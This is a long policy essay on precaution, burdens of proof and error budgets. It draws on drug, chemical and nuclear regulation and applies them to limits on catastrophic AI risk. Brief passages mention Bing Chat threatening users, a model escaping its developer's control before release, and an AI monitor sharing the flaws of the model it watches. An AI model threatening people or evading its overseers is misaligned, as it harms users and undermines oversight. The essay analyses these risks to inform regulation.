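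Casper and colleagues argue that this should come first. They criticize the view that governments should wait for strong evidence of harm before regulating AI. They think waiting can prevent the evidence from ever appearing, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, but the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a good record can mislead, since the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

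To solve this, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully achieved nine of the goals, while Canada, Britain and the United States had each achieved only one, creating a government institute for AI.

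One objection is that these rules would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding work, such as risk assessments, though this is less convincing for a small developer that has made no such promises. Another objection is that documents collected now could lead to stricter regulation later. They reply, persuasively, that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information about what it consumes. Even with process rules, however, a risk assessment may be inconclusive. Better evidence would shrink the group of 700 in the example, but someone would still have to decide what to do with the technologies left in it.

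Supporters of evidence-based policy want strong evidence before governments adopt rules that are costly or hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article in which Bommasani and sixteen co-authors say that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". An industry-wide rule can target the wrong danger, and a rule written for today's models may not suit later ones. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend considering marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. Without that comparison, a government might restrict a model for giving out information that anyone can find online.

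This programme does not require a disaster first. The California report counts theory, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, and notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. It recommends public disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. Many of these measures are also on Casper and colleagues' list, so the two camps now agree on much of what governments should do first.

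They still differ in emphasis. Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 article sets vague goals that opponents of regulation could use to stall, and that it did not disclose the industry ties of five of its authors. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong. A more serious problem is that delaying a powerful model is a highly committal policy, and if a government must meet a high standard before ordering a delay, it is applying a prove-danger-first test to a decision that could prevent irreversible harm. A system for reporting harm cannot solve this problem, because it collects reports only from disasters that people survive.

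The proactionary principle places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. The philosopher Max More developed it in *The Proactionary Principle* as an alternative to precaution, drawing on discussions at a 2004 summit. He argues that the freedom to innovate is valuable in itself and that people learn by acting. He also argues that those who propose a restriction should count the opportunities it would destroy and treat natural dangers, such as disease, as seriously as technological ones. More thinks widespread precaution in the past would have deprived people of chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. If such cases are typical, dangerous technologies are rare, and the "prove safety first" test would hold back hundreds of useful technologies for every dangerous one it stopped.

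That history is weaker evidence about final catastrophes. People can list past technologies only because none of them killed everyone, so the record would look much the same whether humanity had been safe or lucky. Compensation and repair, which More prefers to prohibition, are also impossible after an irreversible catastrophe. The principle partly accounts for this by giving irreversible effects priority over temporary ones and discounting a harm only as far as people can adapt to it. But it also puts proven threats before hypothetical ones and allows restrictions only when a harm is both severe and significantly probable, so a catastrophe of unknown probability might never justify them, however bad it would be.

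In 2023 More applied similar reasoning to AI. The futurist David Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, replied that More seemed to offer only two choices, stopping AI out of fear or hurrying to get its benefits. More's own principle allows other options, because it permits measures in proportion to the likely harm. If tests could not show that a model was safe, a proposal for inexpensive safeguards might meet More's burden of proof, since the safeguards would sacrifice little of the benefit. A proposal for a long ban would need much stronger evidence.

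## What safety-first rules have prevented and what they have cost

More's list of technologies that precaution might have stopped is speculative, because nobody applied the principle to chlorinated water or X-rays at the time. Governments have since imposed safety-first rules on medicines, chemicals and nuclear power, and researchers have tried to measure the results.

### Medicines

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent that it had not tested, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

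Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used this law against thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness. From 1960 she repeatedly sent the application back because the company's evidence was weak. She suspected that the drug damaged nerves but had no proof that it harmed unborn children. By the time doctors made that link in late 1961, thalidomide had caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children worldwide. In the United States, where the company had only handed out samples to doctors, the number was about 17. Because inconclusive evidence counted against the company, Kelsey could block the drug without first knowing that it caused malformations.

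The thalidomide disaster led Congress to pass a stricter drug law in 1962, although the old law had kept thalidomide off the American market. The new law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The added requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Peltzman asked whether the new requirement was worth its cost. Companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the market before 1962 to estimate how many would have appeared without the law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an account by critics of the agency, the model predicts 41 a year after 1962. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far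 more from missing effective drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), from a libertarian magazine, puts the loss at $300–400 million a year and adds that, by Peltzman's estimate, the law did not reduce the share of new drugs that were ineffective.

The FDA replied that most of the missing drugs were minor variations on existing ones and that important advances had continued at about the same rate. The law was also not the only cause of the decline. Introductions of new drugs had already peaked in the late 1950s, and research became less productive in Britain too. By the late 1960s, companies got about a third as many new drugs for their money as at the start of the decade in Britain, and about a sixth as many in America. The larger fall in America suggests that the law was still responsible for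 a large share of the decline there.

Another weakness of Peltzman's method is that he inferred a drug's value mainly from its sales, assuming that doctors soon stop prescribing drugs that don't work. He checked this assumption against expert ratings, but doctors often cannot tell from their own patients whether a drug works, which is why researchers run controlled trials. If doctors keep prescribing useless drugs, sales make those drugs look valuable, and the calculation understates the benefit of keeping them off the market.

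Comparisons between countries avoid this problem because they involve drugs that patients elsewhere could get. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. Critics called this the drug lag. But British patients also got practolol, a heart drug that the FDA had not approved and that damaged some people's eyes before its maker withdrew it in the 1970s.

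Covid-19 vaccines are a more recent example of the harm waiting can do. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Regulators moved faster but still required large trials, so the finding supports proving safety more quickly, not dropping the requirement to prove it first.

### A standard of proof for each disease

In a standard drug trial, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. Statisticians call this a false positive, but it is closer to a missed danger than a false alarm, because it lets the drug through. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what this rate should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

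They compare two harms per patient, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, which they put at 0.07. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, whose severity they define as

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + patients)

where each year of disability counts according to how bad it is. They also count the harm to people given a useless drug during the trial, and the delay for everyone else when a trial needs more participants. They assume that a new drug is as likely to work as not.

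Once the trial results are in, the regulator should approve a drug as long as the probability that it is useless is below the break-even value, B/(B + L). Here B, the benefit of going ahead, is the severity of the disease, and L, the loss, is 0.07. The third column of the table shows the break-even value, and the last column shows the false-positive rate that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend for the trial.

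| Disease | Severity | Break-even probability that the drug is useless | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 91% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 88% | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 72% | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 63% | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 42% | 1.2% |

The standard 2.5% is therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated how severe a disease would have to be for the standard trial, with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, to be ideal. The answer was 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases.

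The high figures depend on the model's generous assumption that rejecting an effective drug means losing a complete cure, although the drug in the model improves patients' results only slightly. A drug that removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer would do about as much good as its side effects do harm. For a viral pneumonia of that severity with even fewer patients, the model recommends a rate of only 4.5%.

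A lax threshold might also encourage companies to test more useless drugs. If one candidate in ten worked, instead of one in two, the best rate for pancreatic cancer would fall from 28% to about 8.5% in a trial of the same size. The 0.07 figure is an average for ordinary treatments, so it is a poor guide to the harm from a drug as harmful as thalidomide. These objections may change the exact percentages, but the standard should still depend on the disease.

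### Chemicals

The United States applied a much weaker rule to industrial chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling about 62,000 existing chemicals without new safety data. To order tests on one of them, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure was substantial, which was often difficult without test results. Over the next three decades, the agency required tests on about 200 of these chemicals and restricted only five chemicals or chemical groups. Companies had to notify the agency before making a new chemical, but about 85% of their notices contained no health data.

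In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos. Two years later, when nobody seriously doubted that asbestos killed people, a federal court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not shown, as the law required, that the ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and the agency must now make a finding on the safety of each new chemical before a company can sell it.

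The European Union adopted the opposite rule in 2006, under the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical each year must register it and supply safety data, with more data for larger quantities. Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by the final deadline in 2018. Registration is not approval, and for most chemicals officials still have to show an unacceptable risk before they can impose a restriction.

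The evidence is also uneven. In 2018 the EU's chemicals agency found important safety information missing from most of the files it checked, though it had picked many of them because it suspected gaps.

Before the law passed, the European Commission forecast total costs of €2.8–5.2 billion and health benefits of about €50 billion over 30 years. The benefit figure was little more than an illustration, because it assumed that chemicals cause 1% of all disease and that the law would prevent a tenth of that. Comparing the two regimes shows clearly that the burden of proof affects how much people learn about chemicals, but it gives no comparable measure of lives saved.

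### Nuclear power

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 led Japan to stop all nuclear power production within 14 months. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died as a result of the shutdown. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity, and power companies replaced it mostly with more expensive imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by only about 15% in regions that had used little nuclear power. This difference allowed the researchers to separate the effect of prices from that of nationwide changes, such as energy-saving campaigns.

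The study used monthly data from 21 cities between 2007 and 2014. A 10% rise in price reduced household electricity use by about 3%, and the response was stronger in winter than in summer. Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating. Each day below freezing raised the month's death rate by about 0.7%, mainly through heart and circulatory disease. Higher prices made freezing weather deadlier but had no clear effect at other temperatures, as one would expect if people were dying because they heated their homes less.

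Neidell and colleagues conclude that the shutdown killed more people than the accident. They attribute 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. These cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate across the country would mean more than 4,500 deaths. By comparison, about 1,232 people died because of the evacuation around the plant, and one projection puts eventual deaths from radiation at 130.

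That comparison alone does not show that the shutdown was a mistake, because closing other reactors could only prevent deaths from future accidents, not from one that had already happened. To save 4,500 lives in four years, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima, or one far worse. It was therefore plausibly a mistake, unless the remaining reactors were extremely dangerous. The evacuation deaths should also be counted partly as a harm of precaution, since evacuation was itself a precaution.

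The estimate has weaknesses. Oil prices were high in 2012 for other reasons, and the national figure assumes that people everywhere respond to prices and cold as they do in large cities. But the estimate also leaves out deaths from added air pollution. The evidence on summer heat is contradictory. A study reported by the news site Context found that the drive to save electricity, including pleas to use less air conditioning, led to about 7,710 more deaths a year. However, deaths from heat fell after the earthquake in the prefectures that cut their electricity use most.

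Germany also phased out nuclear power after Fukushima, closing about half of its capacity in 2011 and its last reactors in 2023. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022) puts the cost at €3–8 billion a year. Jarvis, Akshaya Jha and Olivier Deschenes trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict the hourly output of every power plant, then ran it with the closed reactors still operating (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). They found that coal plants and imports had filled most of the gap, and that most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. Their 2019 draft had put the cost at about $12 billion a year, so the figure is sensitive to the method.

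Suppose a German accident would do €200 billion of damage, somewhat more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. Under the break-even rule, the closures would then justify their cost only if they removed a 1.5–4% annual risk of such an accident. That is one accident every 25 to 67 years among the closed reactors, and no regulator would knowingly license reactors that dangerous.

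Estimates of total deaths range from 5,800 to 24,000. The upper estimate, from the campaign group WePlanet (2026), is probably too high because the group assumed that coal replaced almost all of the lost power.

The closures may also be permanent. The investor Garry Tan reports in *Merz Called It a Mistake. Then He Called It Irreversible* that Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026 and irreversible two months later. Restraint is supposed to keep options open, but dismantling reactors removes the option of using them again.

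### Dangers recognised too late

Acting too late can do much more harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and a previous volume from 2001 examine hazards that governments could have dealt with sooner. British factory inspectors warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. The 2001 volume cites an estimate that the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 deaths and illnesses if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

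Leaded petrol shows how requiring proof of danger before acting can keep a hazard in use. After several workers died making the lead additive, American health officials called a conference in 1925. A committee of experts found no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research. The lead industry funded most of that research for the next forty years. The United States did not finish removing lead from petrol for cars until 1996, long after studies had linked even low exposure to damage in children's brains.

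Caution at the outset might not have protected the ozone layer. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous or flammable refrigerants. CFCs would have passed any test a regulator was likely to require, since nobody suspected until 1974 that they could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. In a NASA simulation of a world without controls on CFCs, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The agreement is probably the best example of successful precaution against a global danger, and it depended on scientists who kept looking for harm decades after CFCs went on sale.

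These histories are a biased sample. The first volume covers concerns that people did not take seriously enough and that later evidence justified, according to a commentary from the Cambridge Network. A reader who sees only warnings that came true will conclude that regulators should heed every warning.

In the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted only four as regulatory false alarms: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Most of the others involved a real risk, an unresolved one or a warning that had never led to regulation.

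The review shows that critics often call a warning false too quickly, but not that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken. An unresolved risk may still turn out to be a false alarm, and the review started from cases that someone had noticed and written about. Peltzman's 25 missing drugs a year could not appear on such a list, because nobody knows what they would have been.

### Whether precaution forbids every option

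The drug lag illustrates Sunstein's objection that strong precaution paralyses regulators by forbidding every option. Regulators can cause deaths by blocking a drug as well as by approving one. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, fearing losses more than missed gains and judging a danger by how easily they can picture it.

The nuclear cases fit this explanation well. A 2015 survey found that 81% of Germans supported the phase-out, and Deschenes suggests this is partly because a reactor accident is easy to imagine, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. Neidell and colleagues make the same point about deaths from cold. Drug regulators face similar pressure because patients injured by an approved drug can be identified and may sue, while patients who die without an unapproved drug usually never learn that it would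 have saved them.

On this record, restraint can kill, but people could still compare the options and choose between them. German officials knew far more about deaths from coal smoke than about the chance of a reactor accident, so if they had applied precaution consistently, they would have closed the coal plants first. Kelsey had little difficulty deciding about thalidomide because other sedatives were available. Precaution leads to paralysis only if every possible harm counts equally, however weak the evidence for it. Sunstein is right that the strongest wordings of the principle imply this, but Steel's requirement of proportionality avoids it.

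### Whether societies become safe through trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case against precaution in the 1980s. He argued that nobody can know in advance which technologies are safe, so a rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error also prevents people from learning. He preferred resilience, the ability to cope with harm when it comes, over trying to anticipate every danger. Because wealth makes people more resilient, he thought expensive precautions could leave a society less safe.

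Some of the evidence supports him. Japanese households that could no longer afford as much heating became less safe in the way he described. The drug lag is another example, because British doctors were learning to use medicines that American doctors could not prescribe.

Trial and error has not reliably corrected mistakes. Doctors recognised the harm from thalidomide within a few years because the malformations were rare, obvious and present at birth. Lead slightly lowered intelligence across whole populations, but no parent or doctor could see the loss in a single child. Asbestos took decades to cause cancer. People learn from an error only if they notice it, trace it to its cause and have the power to stop it, and companies that profit from a product have reasons to obstruct all three.

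Wildavsky knew that critics such as the philosopher Robert Goodin thought trial and error suitable only when the errors are small. Defenders of precaution can accept much of Wildavsky's argument and limit the principle to harm that is both catastrophic and irreversible, much as Taleb and co-authors limit it to risks of ruin. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would then govern most drugs and chemicals, and probably most reactors, since even Fukushima left Japan able to investigate the accident and compensate victims. The principle would still cover CFCs, because they threatened the whole planet and stay in the atmosphere for decades.

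This reply deals with most of the harms described above, because they came from rules that the narrower principle would not support. It also leaves the narrower principle with little evidence in its favour. The ozone agreement succeeded, but companies soon found substitutes for CFCs, so restraint was cheap. Advocates will also disagree about what counts as catastrophic. Many Germans who supported the phase-out would have counted a reactor accident as catastrophic.

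### What carries over to advanced AI

Drug regulation is the most useful model for AI because the best threshold for evidence depends on what patients stand to gain and lose. By the same reasoning, a regulator could accept weaker evidence for an AI system that helps dying patients than for one that answers shopping questions, if both could cause the same harm. The chemical laws suggest that requiring data does little good unless someone checks it.

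A drug trial tests one product against one disease, whereas people can use the same AI model for thousands of tasks. AEI therefore argues that general precautionary rules suit such models badly, and that governments should regulate specific applications instead. That would work for a model that gives bad medical advice, but not for one that escapes its developer's control before anyone has built an application with it.

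The larger difficulty is that nearly all of the failures in this record were local, observable and survivable. Individual patients took thalidomide, doctors saw its effects, and its makers withdrew it. The record is therefore much better evidence about the losses from false alarms than about the losses from a missed global catastrophe, of which it contains no example. Ozone depletion came close, but scientists caught it in time.

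If holding back AI did no more harm than measured false alarms have done, the possibility that AI could kill everyone would justify almost any restraint. Neidell and colleagues' national figure for Japan is about 1,100 deaths a year. If holding back AI for a year caused as many deaths, and a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the break-even probability of catastrophe, above which the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost, would be about 1 in 7 million. But Japan gave up only cheaper electricity. If AI could prevent all of the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom counts, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths, and the break-even probability would rise to about 0.8%, more than 50,000 times higher. Past regimes cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because none of them held back a technology that might have done so much good or so much harm.

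## How an error budget limits total risk

That break-even probability of 0.8% applies to a single decision about whether to delay. AI companies release new models several times a year, and a risk worth taking once may not be worth taking a hundred times. An error budget sets a fixed limit on total failure. People choose a total they can tolerate, list the activities that could cause failure and give each one a share. When an activity has used up its share, they stop it until they have made it safer or a new budget period begins.

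### Downtime that engineers can spend

Software companies use error budgets to decide how often to update a service. Developers want to release new features quickly, while the engineers responsible for reliability want fewer changes, because any change can break something. As Google's *Embracing Risk* explains, the two teams agree on a target for each quarter, such as answering 99.999% of requests. The remaining 0.001% is the budget, and a fault that makes 0.0002% of requests fail uses up a fifth of it. The company continues releasing updates while some of the budget is left. If the budget runs out, the company halts releases and puts more work into testing. Failures that the developers did not cause, such as a network outage, also count against the budget.

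An error budget can also be measured in minutes. A service that aims to be available 99.9% of the time is allowed about 43 minutes of downtime a month, according to Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. A team that has used only five of those minutes so far can release new features faster, while one that has used forty should slow down.

Google sets reliability targets below 100%, because each further improvement can cost a hundred times as much as the one before, and people using an unreliable phone would not notice the difference. It treats each target as both a minimum and a maximum, since a service that greatly exceeds its target has probably missed chances to add features.

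An error budget works because the failures are visible, small and recoverable. A monitoring system counts them, so both teams know how much of the budget is left. The service recovers after a fault, and one fault usually uses only part of the budget, so the teams have time to react. Google makes an exception for more serious failures. If a contacts app sometimes fails to show profile pictures, engineers can fix it while people keep using it, but if the app showed someone's private contacts to a stranger, Google would take the whole service down.

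An irreversible catastrophe meets none of these conditions. It cannot serve as a warning by using up only part of the budget, and if it kills everyone, nobody is left to halt the next release. People can budget only for its probability, which no monitoring system can measure. Suppose two companies each have a total risk budget of 1% and make 50 releases without a catastrophe. If each release carried a risk of 0.01% at the first company and 1% at the second, the first has used half of its budget, while the second has taken a total risk of 39%. Their records can easily look the same, because the second company had a 61% chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

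### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

The best-known target of this kind is for airliners. The average probability of each catastrophic system failure should be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, traces this figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of them resulted from the aircraft's systems. That left one in 10 million hours for all the systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so the officials assumed that there were no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share:

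10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA kept the figure when it reissued the guidance in August 2024, and Britain's Military Aviation Authority gives much the same derivation in *Regulatory Article 1230*. The inputs were rough, but the FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, a test nobody could run on a budget for human extinction.

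In addition to the numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. It rejects a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen. Engineers usually reach such low probabilities by multiplying the chances of several failures, which is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to look for common causes, such as a fire that disables two systems at once.

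The aviation target limits the risk per hour, so the total risk grows with the amount of flying. If airliners flew 50 million hours a year and just met the limit of one in 10 million per hour for all systems together, they would average five catastrophic failures a year. The FAA says its numbers are not goals for the accident rate. The airline industry can survive crashes and learn from them, but humanity can't recover from extinction, so a budget for extinction has to limit the total risk.

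Nuclear regulators set targets for damage to the reactor and harm to the public. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), which proposes similar rules for AI, American reactor designs must keep expected core damage below once in 10,000 years. A fleet of 400 reactors that only just met this target would average one damaged core every 25 years. Core damage might not kill anyone, because the containment building may hold in the radiation. The target for public harm, set in 1983, is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to certain other risks of death that Americans face. For example, if those other risks killed one person in 2,000 each year, reactor accidents could kill at most one in 2 million.

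*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how regulators set such limits. The American nuclear regulator consulted the public and compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and few have weighed costs and benefits systematically.

In March 2026 the American nuclear regulator finalised optional licensing rules for advanced reactors. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a law firm's summary, explains that these rules set maximum radiation doses for defined accidents. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* adds that the regulator changed its original proposal on health objectives. The older targets are therefore not the only standard for new American reactors.

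Britain sets two limits on the yearly risk of death that each plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This suits catastrophic risks better than Google's approach because operators are not entitled to use up the whole allowance.

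The limits vary widely for large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. For an accident that kills eight billion people, the Dutch formula would allow a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, which is far too small to be a practical limit for AI.

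### The Faust parameter and repeated releases

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson defined a person's Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. Aaronson's trade was for knowledge, although Häggström describes it as one for protection from other dangers.

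In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that the 2% was only the risk he would tolerate, not a prediction, as some readers had thought. He separately estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. The extinction estimate alone would use up almost all the risk he would tolerate from AI.

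One could also choose the total by adapting Bostrom's timing model to count the risk of extinction during a delay instead of ordinary deaths. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and safe superintelligence would end them. If safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, a year's delay is worthwhile only while the AI risk is above about 1%. This threshold depends on both assumed rates, but it gives a reason for choosing a particular total.

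Aaronson's 2% was a total for the whole project of building advanced AI. Häggström warns against treating it as an allowance for each new model. If OpenAI may take a 2% risk with one model, it can claim another 2% for the next, and so can its competitors. If each release carries a 2% risk and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe passes 50% at the 35th release.

| Risk per release | After 10 releases | After 35 releases | After 100 releases |
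|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 1.0% |

Working backwards gives the share for each release. If T is the total risk and n the number of releases, each may carry a risk of

1 − (1 − T)^(1/n)

For small totals, this is very close to T/n. A total of 1% over 100 releases leaves 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, for each release, and Aaronson's 2% would leave 0.02%. Whether a developer could demonstrate a risk that low is a separate problem.

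Nobody knows how many releases there will be. If there are 1,000, the same 1% total allows each a risk of 0.001%. If releases continued indefinitely, the risk allowed for each would have to keep shrinking, even as models became more capable, because any fixed risk of ruin becomes a near certainty when it is repeated enough times.

### Shared flaws

The figure of 35 releases assumes that each model carries an independent risk, but models may share the same flaw. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the industry's usual training method is flawed, and that each model trained with a flawed method has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each release considered alone then carries a 2% risk, but 35 releases carry a total risk of only about 4%, because there is a 96% chance that the method is sound and none of the models is dangerous.

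In this example, five safe releases lower the chance that the method is flawed from 4% to about 0.13%. That would be little reassurance if the sixth model could do things the first five could not, since it might be dangerous for a new reason. Häggström's calculation is therefore probably too pessimistic for a series of similar models, but more reasonable for one in which each model is much more capable than the last.

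Dividing the budget does not require knowing how independent the risks are. The total risk can never exceed the sum of the individual risks, so 100 releases at 0.01% each carry a total risk of at most 1%.

The risk estimate for a single release can still be far too low if its safeguards share a flaw. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if two safeguards both fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If they are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01%, which is one release's share of the budget. If the same weakness defeats both, the probability is 1%, so one release uses the budget for all 100. An AI monitor built from the same model as the system it monitors might have this problem, because both could make the same mistakes.

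### Risks before release

Häggström's calculation covers only releases, but a model could escape its developer's control earlier, during testing or internal use, or someone could steal it. Koessler and colleagues include both starting a large training run and releasing a model among the decisions that need a limit on risk. If internal use were as risky as release, a 1% budget for 100 models would leave 0.005% for each stage of each model. Models that a company used but never released would also need shares of the budget. Otherwise the company could keep its most dangerous models in-house and not count their risk.

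Time may be a better unit than releases for dividing the error budget. Aviation regulators count flight hours and nuclear regulators count reactor-years, so an AI regulator could count the months in which a model operates, whether inside or outside the company. A month of running thousands of copies would presumably need a larger share of the budget than a month of running one.

A regulator must also decide how long to wait for harm to appear. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business year, but note that developing a biological weapon can take several years. A limit on harm within 12 months could therefore miss an attack that a model had made possible.

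### Dividing the budget among companies

If five companies each allow themselves a 1% risk, the total risk is about 4.9%, assuming the risks are independent. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. They also warn that if the limits count only the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already cause or are expected to cause, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A fixed share of the total budget prevents this, because it does not grow when a competitor takes more risk.

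Dividing the error budget equally among companies would be simple, but a company that released ten models a year would have to make each one about ten times safer than a company that released only one would. The regulator would also have to reserve part of the budget for new companies.

A shared budget is more flexible than separate limits. American rules for rocket launches used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. According to Koessler and colleagues, the FAA replaced these limits in 2016 with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. This kept the total about the same but let a launch company accept more of one risk in return for less of another. AI companies could similarly trade shares of a risk budget, so that the most valuable models received the largest shares.

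Trading would work badly if companies estimated their own risks. A company that estimated the risk of each model at 0.001% could release ten times as many models as one that estimated it at 0.01%, even if the models were equally dangerous. The regulator would need to check the estimates or make its own. It would also need authority over every company whose models could cause the catastrophe, which is difficult when the companies are in different countries.

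### Proposals for numerical limits on AI risk

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points a new model can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They do not propose specific figures for AI, but they recommend that companies choose risk thresholds, use them to work out which model capabilities require extra safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. Exceeding a risk threshold could also oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator.

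*Affirmative safety* gives illustrative probability limits of 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control over AI, 1 in 100,000 for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The paper lists these limits without a time period. If the limit for loss of control applied to each developer every year, 20 developers could together create a risk of up to 1 in 5,000 a year, or about 2% over a century.

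*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) asks developers to commit to a maximum level of risk. Because severity is hard to measure, they could begin by describing a harmful scenario and setting a maximum probability for it. They would have to justify any large departure from the limits in other industries. The paper found that no AI developer had explicitly set such a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored one company's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance. That framework promised to keep risks at an "acceptable" level without defining that level, and had no limit for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

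The main objection to numerical limits is that they are falsely precise, and Koessler and colleagues accept much of this criticism. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody has all the relevant information, since companies know more about their models and governments know more about possible attackers. A company that needs an estimate below 0.01% also has a reason to produce one, and the number may look more scientific than it is. One remedy is to ask different experts about different steps, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the final figure.

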